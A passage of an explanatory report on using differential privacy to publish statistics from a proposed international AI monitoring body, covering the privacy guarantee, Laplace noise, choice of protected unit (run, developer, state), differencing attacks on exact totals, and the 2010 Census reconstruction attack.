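# Differential privacy for publishing statistics from international AI monitoring

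## The publishing task and what differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about published statistics. When it holds, an office's published results would have been almost as likely if any one contributor's data had been missing or different, so readers learn little about that contributor. The office obtains the guarantee by adding noise, a random number of carefully chosen size, to each figure before release. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006. Google and Apple have since used it to gather statistics on how people use their products, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 Census.

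In all of those uses, the data come from thousands or millions of people, and no single person makes much difference to the result. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and the largest of these companies are much bigger than the rest. An international organisation that collected confidential reports from them and wanted to publish totals and counts would want the same guarantee for this much smaller group.

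### What a monitoring body would collect

In this report, a "monitoring body" is an international organisation that would collect confidential reports on advanced AI development and publish statistics from them. Researchers and officials have proposed several, but none exists. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models. A training run is one episode of training a model, and its size is measured in computing operations.

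Most proposals start from computing power ("compute"), because chips are physical and hard to hide. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sketches an International AI Agency modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Companies would first notify national governments of planned frontier training runs, security measures, large data centres and safety test results. Auditors of the largest data centres would later receive detailed, anonymised reports of how the chips are used, and the international agency would monitor whether each national regime worked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a more direct route, in which a developer notifies its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power checks the notification before granting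 access.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven and reporting of compute use in five. A newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have each company log the chip-hours used by every workload, sort the workloads by purpose, and publish the share of compute that goes to each purpose. In its example, research that makes models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute when no slowdown is in force and 20% when one is.

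A monitoring body would have good reasons to publish something. States sign agreements more readily when they can see that others comply, and Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this can decide whether such agreements are politically feasible. The UN board adds that a common, trusted source of information about AI capacities could lower tension between rival powers. Companies have begun to make a similar case for informing the public. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports how it divides its compute, arguing that outsiders need better visibility into AI development.

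The body could not publish everything, because the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make a state less secure, or the state may believe it does. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. According to the UN board, even a basic fact such as a country's compute capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. Anthropic was cooperating voluntarily,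 and a state project reporting to a body on which its rivals sit would be unlikely to disclose more.

Much technical work already deals with protecting confidential information as it is collected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to check what a developer declares about its large-scale computing without exposing its models, data or code to theft. These methods do not prevent leaks through published statistics. Even if inspectors handle every report impeccably, the monitoring body may still reveal a company's figure by publishing a total from which a competitor can work it out.

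Developers also need a common definition of what to count before their figures can be combined into statistics. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) list activities that a narrow definition of a training run would omit, such as training a "teacher" model that the finished model learns from, generating data, or running several versions and keeping only the best. They argue for counting everything a project used, with an itemised report. Two developers who follow different conventions could report very different numbers for the same work, and choosing the noise carefully would not correct a total that combines them.

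### The nearest existing duties

The closest legal parallel to the monitoring body's task is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report each "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. From 1 January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General has a similar duty for reports from whistleblowers.

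The Act has no test for whether an aggregate is anonymous. That might be harmless for a hospital survey, but not for the Office's reports. If the Office reports a single incident of some type in a year when the press has covered trouble at one company, leaving out the company's name will not hide its identity.

The nearest arrangement between governments is a planned warning line between Washington and Beijing. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The channel was still a plan in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times,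 2026) said the dialogue in Shenzhen would create it, and a week later *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed a different result, an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

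Even if the channel worked, it would carry single warnings from one government to another and publish no statistics. But it shows how few sources a statistic can have, since every alert in a published count would come from one of two governments.

### How few contributors there are

A monitoring body might oversee only a few frontier developers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that international governance could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the biggest companies in the world, each carrying out a frontier training run only once or twice a year, which implies 5 to 20 such runs annually. A lower threshold would cover more models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the middle of 2025.

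Lists of this sort rest largely on outside estimates, because developers keep the true numbers to themselves, and there is now good reason to distrust the estimates near the top. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record on one training measure and wrote that laboratories rarely share such data (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The same release put most of the 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). So nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many runs have passed 10²⁶, and any public count of models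 above that line probably includes some that fall below it.

For a monitoring body, this makes the statistics more valuable, since confidential reports would replace guesses, but it also weakens the case for collecting compute figures at all. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous models might soon need too little of it to be noticed. Belfield had already conceded that large algorithmic improvements would greatly weaken the case for the agency. McCandlish drew a milder conclusion, that compute remains important, that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, and that the regulatory threshold should drop to 10²⁵ operations. Lowering the threshold tenfold would add many more runs to the statistics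 but far fewer new developers, because the same companies train model after model.

Concentration is easier to see in hardware than in training runs. The world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of measure), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Frontier developers do not yet use most of this computing power, though Epoch AI expects the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners.

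The company that owns a chip may not be the one using it, so whose secret a figure reveals depends on whether it counts owners or users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic renting capacity from Google, which makes those chips unavailable to Google's own AI laboratory. Tables by owner and by user would list these chips under different companies. The amounts also change quickly, so a company that is mid-sized in one year's table may dominate the next. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

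### An invented table of ten developers

The true figures are secret, so this example uses the ten invented developers below, none of which represents a real company. Their training compute adds up to 100 units, so each developer's figure is also its percentage of the total.

| Developer | Training compute (units) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| B | 25 | 65 |
| C | 15 | 80 |
| D | 8 | 88 |
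| E | 5 | 93 |
| F | 3 | 96 |
| G | 2 | 98 |
| H | 1 | 99 |
| I | 0.6 | 99.6 |
| J | 0.4 | 100 |

The invented population is small and very lopsided, as the real one appears to be. Developers A, B and C account for 80 of the 100 units, and A reports a hundred times as much as J. A monitoring body would want to publish at least the total, probably the number of developers above some size, and perhaps the number that had a serious incident. The body knows every row, but its readers should learn only the published figures and nothing usable about any single row.

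### The definition

Differential privacy limits what readers learn *because* a particular contributor's data went into the calculation. It does not stop them from learning anything at all about a contributor, since useful statistics change what people believe about everyone. If the monitoring body published a typical size for a training run and it turned out smaller than outsiders had assumed, readers would revise their view of every developer, including one that had never sent in a report. The monitoring body could prevent this only by publishing nothing.

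To make that precise, take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one contributor. That contributor's record might be present in D and absent from D′, or the record might have one value in D and another in D′. The ten-developer table with and without row A makes such a pair. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, including whatever random noise it adds. Then M satisfies differential privacy with privacy loss ε (the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

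Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and the left-hand side is the probability that the published result falls in S when the true data are D. Since D and D′ can swap places, the inequality limits both how much more likely and how much less likely one contributor's data can make any result. The privacy loss ε sets that limit. The probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 22,026 at ε = 10. A smaller ε means more protection but also more noise.

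Publishing an exact figure always fails this test. If the body publishes the true total, the result "100" has probability 1 when A is in the table and probability 0 when A is not, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 1. The guarantee therefore requires some randomness.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on what the reader already knows, which makes it very attractive to a body whose readers include intelligence agencies. The inequality must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one row, so the guarantee applies even when a reader already knows nine of the ten rows.

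### What ε means for a reader's beliefs

A published result can raise a reader's odds about any one contributor by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose a reader knows everything about the other contributors and wants to know whether the remaining one, company B, reported a serious incident. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds that B reported an incident by the probability of the published result if it did, divided by the probability of that result if it did not. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε.

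A reader might start with even odds, a belief of 50%, that a suspicion about company B is true. At ε = 1, the published statistics can raise those odds to at most 2.72:1, a belief of about 73% (2.72 / 3.72), or lower the belief to no less than 27%. The reader may become more suspicious but cannot become sure. At ε = 10, the odds can rise to 22,026:1, a belief of 99.995%, which is practically certainty, even though publishing with ε = 10 still satisfies the formal definition of differential privacy.

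| Privacy loss ε | Factor e^ε | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

These figures are upper bounds. Most published results would change a reader's beliefs by less, and a reader who lacks the other nine rows can usually infer less than the one in the calculation. But differential privacy guarantees only the upper bound, and above about ε = 4 that bound gives rather little protection to someone whose secret is a yes or no.

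### Sensitivity and Laplace noise

The amount of noise needed for a given ε depends on how much one contributor can change the statistic, which is called its sensitivity, Δ. A count has a sensitivity of 1, because a contributor who joins, leaves or changes an answer alters it by at most one. The sensitivity of a total is the largest amount that any one contributor could add. Sensitivity has to cover every possible dataset, and compute budgets are multiplying from year to year, so last year's largest value is a poor guide to it.

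The standard method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back with a sharp peak at zero. Its one parameter is the scale b, which the method sets to Δ/ε. The chance of an error larger than t in either direction is e^(−t/b).

The proof that this works compares the probability density of the published figure under D and under D′. Under D, the density at x is proportional to e^(−|x − f(D)|/b), where f(D) is the true value of the statistic. Under D′, it is proportional to e^(−|x − f(D′)|/b), with the same constant. The ratio of the first density to the second is at most e^(|f(D) − f(D′)|/b), because the distances from x to the two true values differ by at most |f(D) − f(D′)|. The true values themselves differ by at most Δ, so the ratio is at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε when b = Δ/ε. This bound holds at every x, so it also holds for the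 probability of any set of results.

When the population is large, the recipe adds little noise relative to the count. Suppose a health office surveys 10,000 people, finds that 900 have a certain illness, and wants to publish the count at ε = 1. The sensitivity is 1, so the noise scale is 1/1 = 1. The error averages one person in size, and the chance that it exceeds three is e^(−3), about 5%. If the noise drawn is +1.4, the office publishes 901.4, or 901 after rounding.

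Suppose an insurer knows every survey answer except one woman's, so the true count must be 900 if she is ill and 899 if she is not. A published count of 901.4 has density 0.123 if she is ill and 0.045 if she is not, a ratio of 2.72, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. If the insurer initially put the chance that she is ill at 50%, it would now put it at 73%. If the noise had been negative and the office had published 898, the insurer's estimate would have fallen to 27%, even though she is ill.

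That protection adds an error of about three people to a count of 900. The office could lower ε to 0.1, where the noise has a scale of 10 and 95% of errors stay within 30 people. If the 10,000 people are a random sample of a larger country, that noise is still smaller than the sampling error, which is up to about 56 people 95% of the time.

This calculation does not use the number 10,000, so the noise would be the same for ten people or ten million. It therefore has little effect on large surveys, but an error of three in either direction would obscure a count over ten developers.

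### Further processing cannot weaken the guarantee

Once the noisy figure is published, anyone can do anything with it without raising the privacy loss. The office may round it, replace an impossible negative count with zero or turn it into a percentage. An adversary may combine it with satellite photographs of data centres and leaked documents, or analyse it with future computers. In every case, the published figure can change a reader's odds by at most a factor of e^ε.

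Let g be any operation on the published result that makes no further use of the confidential data. The output of g lands in a set T exactly when the noisy figure lands in the set of values that g sends to T. That set is one of the sets S in the definition, so the inequality already covers it and the same bound holds for g's output. If g uses randomness of its own, the bound holds for each possible outcome of that randomness, and therefore also on average.

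Older methods of disclosure control offer no comparable guarantee. An office that withholds certain cells from a table has to guess what else its readers know, and a later leak can undo the protection. But differential privacy gives no protection if a thief copies the reports from the monitoring body's servers. And if the body publishes a second figure from the same confidential reports, with fresh noise, the privacy losses from the two releases add up.

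## Deciding who is protected, and from whom

Differential privacy hides the data of one contributor, so the monitoring body must first decide what counts as one contributor, such as a training run, a developer or a whole state. The same amount of noise protects each of these very differently. This choice of protected unit determines which pairs of datasets, D and D′, the guarantee covers.

The 2023 draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), which Near, Darais and colleagues wrote for the US standards agency NIST, uses a coffee stand to show why the unit of privacy matters. The stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to the same customer. If the guarantee protects single sales rather than customers, an adversary who knows what everyone else bought may still be able to tell whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because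 the guarantee covers only datasets that differ by one sale. At ε = 0.1 per sale, a published total would let this adversary estimate the customer's purchases to within 30 cups 95% of the time. Near, Darais and colleagues think the unit is in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε. Designers get little help in choosing it, and *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) argues that they need more detailed guidance.

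### Runs, developers and states

If the unit of protection is a training run, readers cannot be sure whether any particular run took place or how large it was, but they can still learn a good deal about a developer that made many runs. The protection also depends on how developers count runs. A company that reports a teacher model, three discarded versions and the finished model as five runs gets weaker protection for that project than a company that reports the same work as one. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) proposes a compromise for web and mobile applications, protecting everything of one kind that a user contributes. A monitoring body could similarly protect all the runs behind one finished model as a single unit.

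If the unit is a developer, the guarantee hides everything that one company reported, including its number of runs, its compute and its incidents. The body would first have to find all of that data. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the cloud companies also report to the body, a guarantee for Anthropic would have to cover entries in the cloud companies' records as well as Anthropic's own report.

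A state-level guarantee hides the combined activity of every developer in a country. In the ten-developer example, suppose that A, B, D and F are in one country. Together they account for 76 of the 100 units, so the published total would have to be almost as likely if the true total were 24 instead of 100. A figure that imprecise would be useless for most purposes. The problem could be worse in the real industry, since all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates belong to American companies.

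### How protection weakens for a group

A guarantee for a small unit gives a weaker guarantee to any group of such units, a property known as group privacy. If each run has a guarantee of ε, a developer with six runs has a guarantee of 6ε. This is because removing one run can change the probability of a published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all six can change it by at most e^(6ε). A state with four such developers has 24 runs and a guarantee of 24ε.

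The table gives the most that a belief of 50% can rise to, for example the belief that the runs took place at all.

| Privacy loss per run | One run | Developer with six runs | State with 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 95.3% | 99.9994% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.8% | more than 99.9999% |

Readers would reach these limits often. If the six runs did take place and the body publishes a count of runs with Laplace noise, the noise is positive half the time. The published count is then exactly e^(6ε) times as likely with the six runs as without them, and a reader who knows about all the other runs can raise their odds that the six took place by that full factor.

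The body can instead set the guarantee for the larger unit and add more noise. If no developer makes more than six runs, a count of runs needs noise of scale 6 to give each developer ε = 1, and noise of scale 24 to give a state with four developers the same guarantee. If all ten developers made six runs each, the true count would be 60, and the average error would be 6 with the developer-level guarantee and 24 with the state-level one.

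To ensure that no developer counts for more than six runs, the body may have to leave out any further runs, which makes the count too low if a developer exceeds the limit. NIST also warns in its draft about limits that reset. A monthly cap on each person's contributions protects what someone did in one month but does little to protect a habit that continues all year. Annual AI statistics would have the same weakness. A developer that appears in five annual reports, each with ε = 1, has a weaker guarantee of ε = 5 for its whole record.

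### Chips and users are the wrong units

Differential privacy usually protects individual people, and a monitoring body that followed this practice might protect each chip or each user of an AI service. Neither would protect the developer much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1,743,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. With ε = 1 per chip, the body could publish OpenAI's own chip count with an error that rarely exceeded three chips, and the release would still satisfy the formal definition. Protecting the whole fleet at ε = 1 would require a per-chip ε of about 0.0000006. OpenAI also has around a billion users, and a guarantee for each of them would hide the company's user numbers even less.

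*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty in US business statistics. Masking a single employee does too little to protect an employer. Disneyland Resort says it has about 36,000 employees, apparently rounded to the nearest thousand, which suggests that it wants its headcount to stay uncertain by much more than one job. But masking all of Disneyland would ruin the figures for the regional economy.

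A claim of differential privacy can hide the fact that the guarantee covers less than a whole person. An expert quoted in *We Need a Standard* (2025) described companies that advertised protection for users but actually protected devices. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) notes that the guarantee on a Facebook dataset about shared web links covered single actions, not the people who took them. A monitoring body that publishes an ε should state the unit of protection next to it.

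### Who would try to read more from the figures

Rival developers are the most obvious adversaries, because each knows its own row of the table exactly. In the ten-developer example, B can subtract its own 25 units from any published total to get a figure for the other nine.

The guarantee already allows for contributors pooling what they know. A single company can also know about several contributors' compute without any collusion. SpaceX, for example, trains its own models and rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it knows its own compute and part of what these two competitors use.

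Intelligence services may know far more than rival developers, and they can keep every statistic the monitoring body has issued. The body can limit what those statistics add to their knowledge only if it tracks the combined privacy loss.

Member states are harder to deal with, because they may have official access to some of the reports. Webb and colleagues studied a quarterly census of American employment and wages whose data have 54 owners: the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. Each can publish from its own part of the data. Under the current method, which withholds some cells of each table, a state's release combined with the federal one could expose businesses in another state.

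An international body would face the same risk if national regulators collected the reports first and also published their own figures. If the body's total satisfies differential privacy, an exact figure from one government can still expose the developers it covers, but it cannot weaken the guarantee for developers elsewhere. The body also has to decide whether member governments receive the noisy figures or the exact ones, since noise in the public figures does not protect developers from an official who has seen the exact ones.

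### What is already public

A published statistic does harm only if it improves on what these adversaries can already find out. They can find out quite a lot about how much computing capacity a large developer uses.

Epoch AI's analysts work from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Their *Methodology* describes how they count the cooling units outside a data centre, estimate the power that the chips draw, and work out from the owner's purchases which chips are probably inside. They expect their estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. As of 3 December 2026, their database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. They often cannot tell who is using a site. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives estimates of 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, but lists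 the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

Company disclosures fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has reported its total power capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. One company's filing can also reveal another's compute. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX disclosed in an investor filing that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

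Epoch AI combined evidence of this kind into estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

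The ranges are wide where outsiders cannot see how a parent company divides its chips, so Epoch AI is least certain about Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory. It is most certain about SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five.

If the monitoring body published the exact combined capacity of these companies, OpenAI could subtract its own figure and learn the sum for the other four. If the errors in the four estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped, knowing that sum would narrow the range for Google DeepMind's capacity from a width of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to about 1.0 million. If Anthropic and Meta also told OpenAI their figures, the range would shrink to about 150,000. An exact total would therefore give one rival only a moderate improvement on public estimates, but it would let a coalition work out Google DeepMind's capacity almost exactly.

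The size of a training run is much harder for outsiders to see than capacity. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training one model or serving millions of customers, and outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude until Anthropic corrected them. Publishing a total for training compute would therefore reveal more than publishing a total for capacity. More of this information may soon become public. Dean and Larsen suggest that each company publish how it divides its compute every two weeks, and Anthropic has already released a snapshot of its own division. The body would need to review what is public before each release, because noise cannot protect information that a company has already announced.

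### What developers say they would lose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes several commercial risks of disclosure. The way a company divides its compute could reveal its research strategy to competitors, who might also learn of a new training run well before the model's release. News that one company had moved much of its compute to internal research could also push others to speed up, which would defeat the purpose of many proposed agreements. Charnock and colleagues think companies can avoid most of these risks by publishing general summaries and sending the details privately to regulators.

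A training-compute figure can also reveal how good a company's methods are, because a rival could test the released model and work out how efficiently the company trains. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic admitted that publishing the company's data hurt it competitively, IT之家 reported, but he considered the issue important enough to accept the harm. A company whose figure leaks through an official statistic does not get to make that choice.

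Many of the industry's most valuable secrets would never enter these statistics. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists model weights, architecture, training methods and training data among the things developers want to keep from outside evaluators. A table of compute totals contains none of these. Publishing incident counts would mainly harm developers' reputations. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests removing developers' names from damaging reports, but with so few developers, readers may still be able to identify them.

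NIST's draft suggests testing a unit against such harms by writing down two situations that an adversary would like to tell apart and checking whether the guarantee covers that pair. For a monitoring body, the test might look like this:

| What the adversary wants to know | Smallest unit that covers it |
|---|---|
| Did company B start a particular run this year? | Training run |
| Did B use 25 units of compute or 35, over several runs? | Developer |
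| Did B have any serious incident? | Developer |
| Do the developers in one state use 60 units or 76? | State |

The developer is the natural unit to protect, because this covers the commercial harms without hiding most of the world's compute. But it protects states less well. At ε = 1 per developer, a state with four developers has a guarantee of only ε = 4, which allows an observer's belief about that state to rise from 50% to as much as 98.2%. Governments that regard national capacity as a strategic secret may find that unacceptable.

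### Hiding that a developer exists, or how large it is

An adversary can try to learn whether a contributor is in the data (membership inference) or what value it contributed (attribute inference). Standard differential privacy protects against both because it compares the data with and without each contributor. Hiding membership makes sense for a hospital survey, because being in a database of patients can reveal an illness.

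Webb and colleagues argue that hiding membership in a dataset makes much less sense for businesses, which have premises and advertise for customers. Hiding Disneyland's membership would mean making its contribution indistinguishable from an ice-cream shop's. They instead assume that attackers already know a company's rough size, and they try to stop published figures from making that estimate much more precise. This approach suits the well-known AI companies. In the ten-developer table, A's existence doesn't need protecting, but hiding its presence in the total would still require enough noise to cover its 40 units.

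Treating the developers' names as public would not by itself reduce that noise. A guarantee that hides every possible value must still cover a change in A's figure from 40 to 0, which changes the total exactly as much as deleting A. The noise shrinks only if the body also narrows the range of values it promises to make hard to tell apart, as guarantees built for attribute inference do.

The existence of some contributors is itself secret, however. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's chart of its own progress in December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. A company may complete a training run months before the public hears of the model, so the early knowledge that worries Charnock and colleagues is knowledge of membership, meaning whether a run is in the data at all.

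A secret state project is a stronger case. Suppose ten frontier developers are publicly known, and a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a government secretly runs an eleventh. If the body publishes an exact count of 11, the reader learns that the project exists. If it publishes the count with noise at ε = 1 per developer, the reader's estimate can rise to at most 23.2%. This assurance would give the government one less reason to leave the project out of its reports. Other governments might object that they joined the agreement to find out about such projects. The guarantee applies only to published statistics, so the body's inspectors could still tell member states about the project in confidence if the agreement allowed it.

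Hiding whether a developer is in the data takes little noise in a count, where any developer adds one, but much more in a total, where a secret project might add 20 units. The body could treat the names of announced developers as public and protect the membership of everyone else. But its total would still need enough noise to hide the largest project that a government might plausibly keep secret.

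## Testing whether exact figures would reveal one developer

Noise makes published figures less useful, so the monitoring body should first check whether exact figures would do any harm. They would in the ten-developer example. Suppose the body publishes the total training compute (100 units), the combined compute of the three largest developers (80) and the compute of the largest (40), without naming anyone. Developer C knows that it used 15 units and that it ranks third. It subtracts 40 and 15 from 80 and gets 25, which is exactly what B used.

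### Subtracting one published figure from another

C needs both the 80 and the 40 to work out exactly how much B used. From the 80 alone, C learns that A and B used 65 units between them, so B could have used anything from 15 to 32.5. From the 40 alone, C learns only that B used no more than 40.

Other readers can do the same arithmetic, but it tells them less about B's figure. If press coverage has already made clear that B is the second-largest developer, the table gives the values for B that each reader would still consider possible after seeing all three figures.

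| Reader | What B might have used (units) |
|---|---|
| An outsider with no other information | 20 to 37.1 |
| D, which knows its own 8 | 20 to 32 |
| An outsider who estimates from satellite images that C, in third place, used 12 to 18 | 22 to 28 |
| C, which knows its own 15 but not its rank | 20 to 25 |
| C, which knows its own 15 and that it ranks third | 25 |

An outsider has to work out even a range for B's use. B and C used 40 units between them, and B used at least as much as C, so B used at least 20. The other seven developers shared the remaining 20 units, so the largest of them used at least about 2.9. C used at least that much, which leaves B with at most about 37.1.

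A reader can find such ranges for any set of figures by writing each published total as an equation and each ranking as an inequality, adding whatever it already knows, and asking standard optimisation software for the smallest and largest values that fit. The monitoring body can run the same calculation before every release, for each of the 90 ways in which one of ten developers might spy on another. (Business statisticians run a simpler check on single totals, the p% rule.)

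Leaving out the largest developer's figure would protect B only until A announced its own compute, and companies do make such announcements. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023), written by US Census Bureau staff and advisers, calls this kind of protection brittle. It notes that business statistics are prone to this problem because one company's protection can depend on what its competitors do with their own data.

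A reader can also subtract one quarter's total from the next. Suppose D joins the agreement in the second quarter and the total rises from 92 to 100. If no other developer's compute changed, D used 8 units. In practice the others would have grown too, which would hide D's figure. But a careful statistician would then want to publish a growth rate for the nine original developers alone, so that readers don't mistake D's arrival for growth, and a reader could use that rate to calculate D's figure. If the first total was 80, the nine grew by 15% and the second total is 100, then the nine now use 92 units and D uses 8. Similarly, if a developer corrects an old report and the body reissues the exact total, the difference between the old and new totals is the size of the correction.

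Counts can also reveal individual developers' incidents. If the body reports that two of the three largest developers, A, B and C, had a serious incident, and C had none, then C knows that both A and B did.

### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

With ten unknowns, these attacks need only pencil and paper. The 2010 US Census covered 309 million people, and for decades statistical offices assumed that nobody could work out individual answers from tables on that scale. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after testing that assumption, and statisticians have argued about the test since.

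The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census. Most described census blocks, the smallest areas it uses, some of which have a single resident. Its main protection was swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households nearby before tabulation. The Bureau still considered the swapped records confidential. When it released individual records to researchers, it gave them only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it computed the published tables from the same swapped records, and the only further protection was aggregation.

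*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how Census Bureau staff and contractors tried to recover individual records from published counts. They took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and treated every count as an equation about how many people had a given combination of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They then used optimisation software to find a set of individual records that reproduced every count. This is called a reconstruction attack, and the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had predicted in 2003 that it would work if an office published enough accurate statistics.

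The simplest cases resemble C's subtraction. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident. One table gives this person's race as white, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and another shows that he is not Hispanic. Together, they give a full record that appears in none of them. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one set of 16 records fits its tables. That set includes only one man aged 67 to 69, and he is white. Anyone who knew this man's name, age and address could work out the race in his census record.

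For 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, Abowd and colleagues proved that only one set of records fits the tables when ages are sorted into 38 groups. An attacker can prove this too, because the calculation uses only published data. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could have one or more characteristics wrong. The tables were made from the records after swapping, but swapping had changed little. With grouped ages, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched people's original census answers, compared with 46.6% with exact ages, which most block tables don't contain.

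To attach names to the reconstructed records, the team used four commercial databases from around 2010 that listed names, addresses, sex and dates of birth. For each record, they looked for a person with the same block, sex and age, then added the record's race and ethnicity to that person's entry. This produced 166.1 million matches, of which the team confirmed 68.5 million, or 41%, against the confidential census answers. The commercial data were often out of date or wrong, so the team also simulated an attacker with accurate names, addresses and ages. That attacker would make 267.8 million matches and be right about 208.5 million, or 78%.

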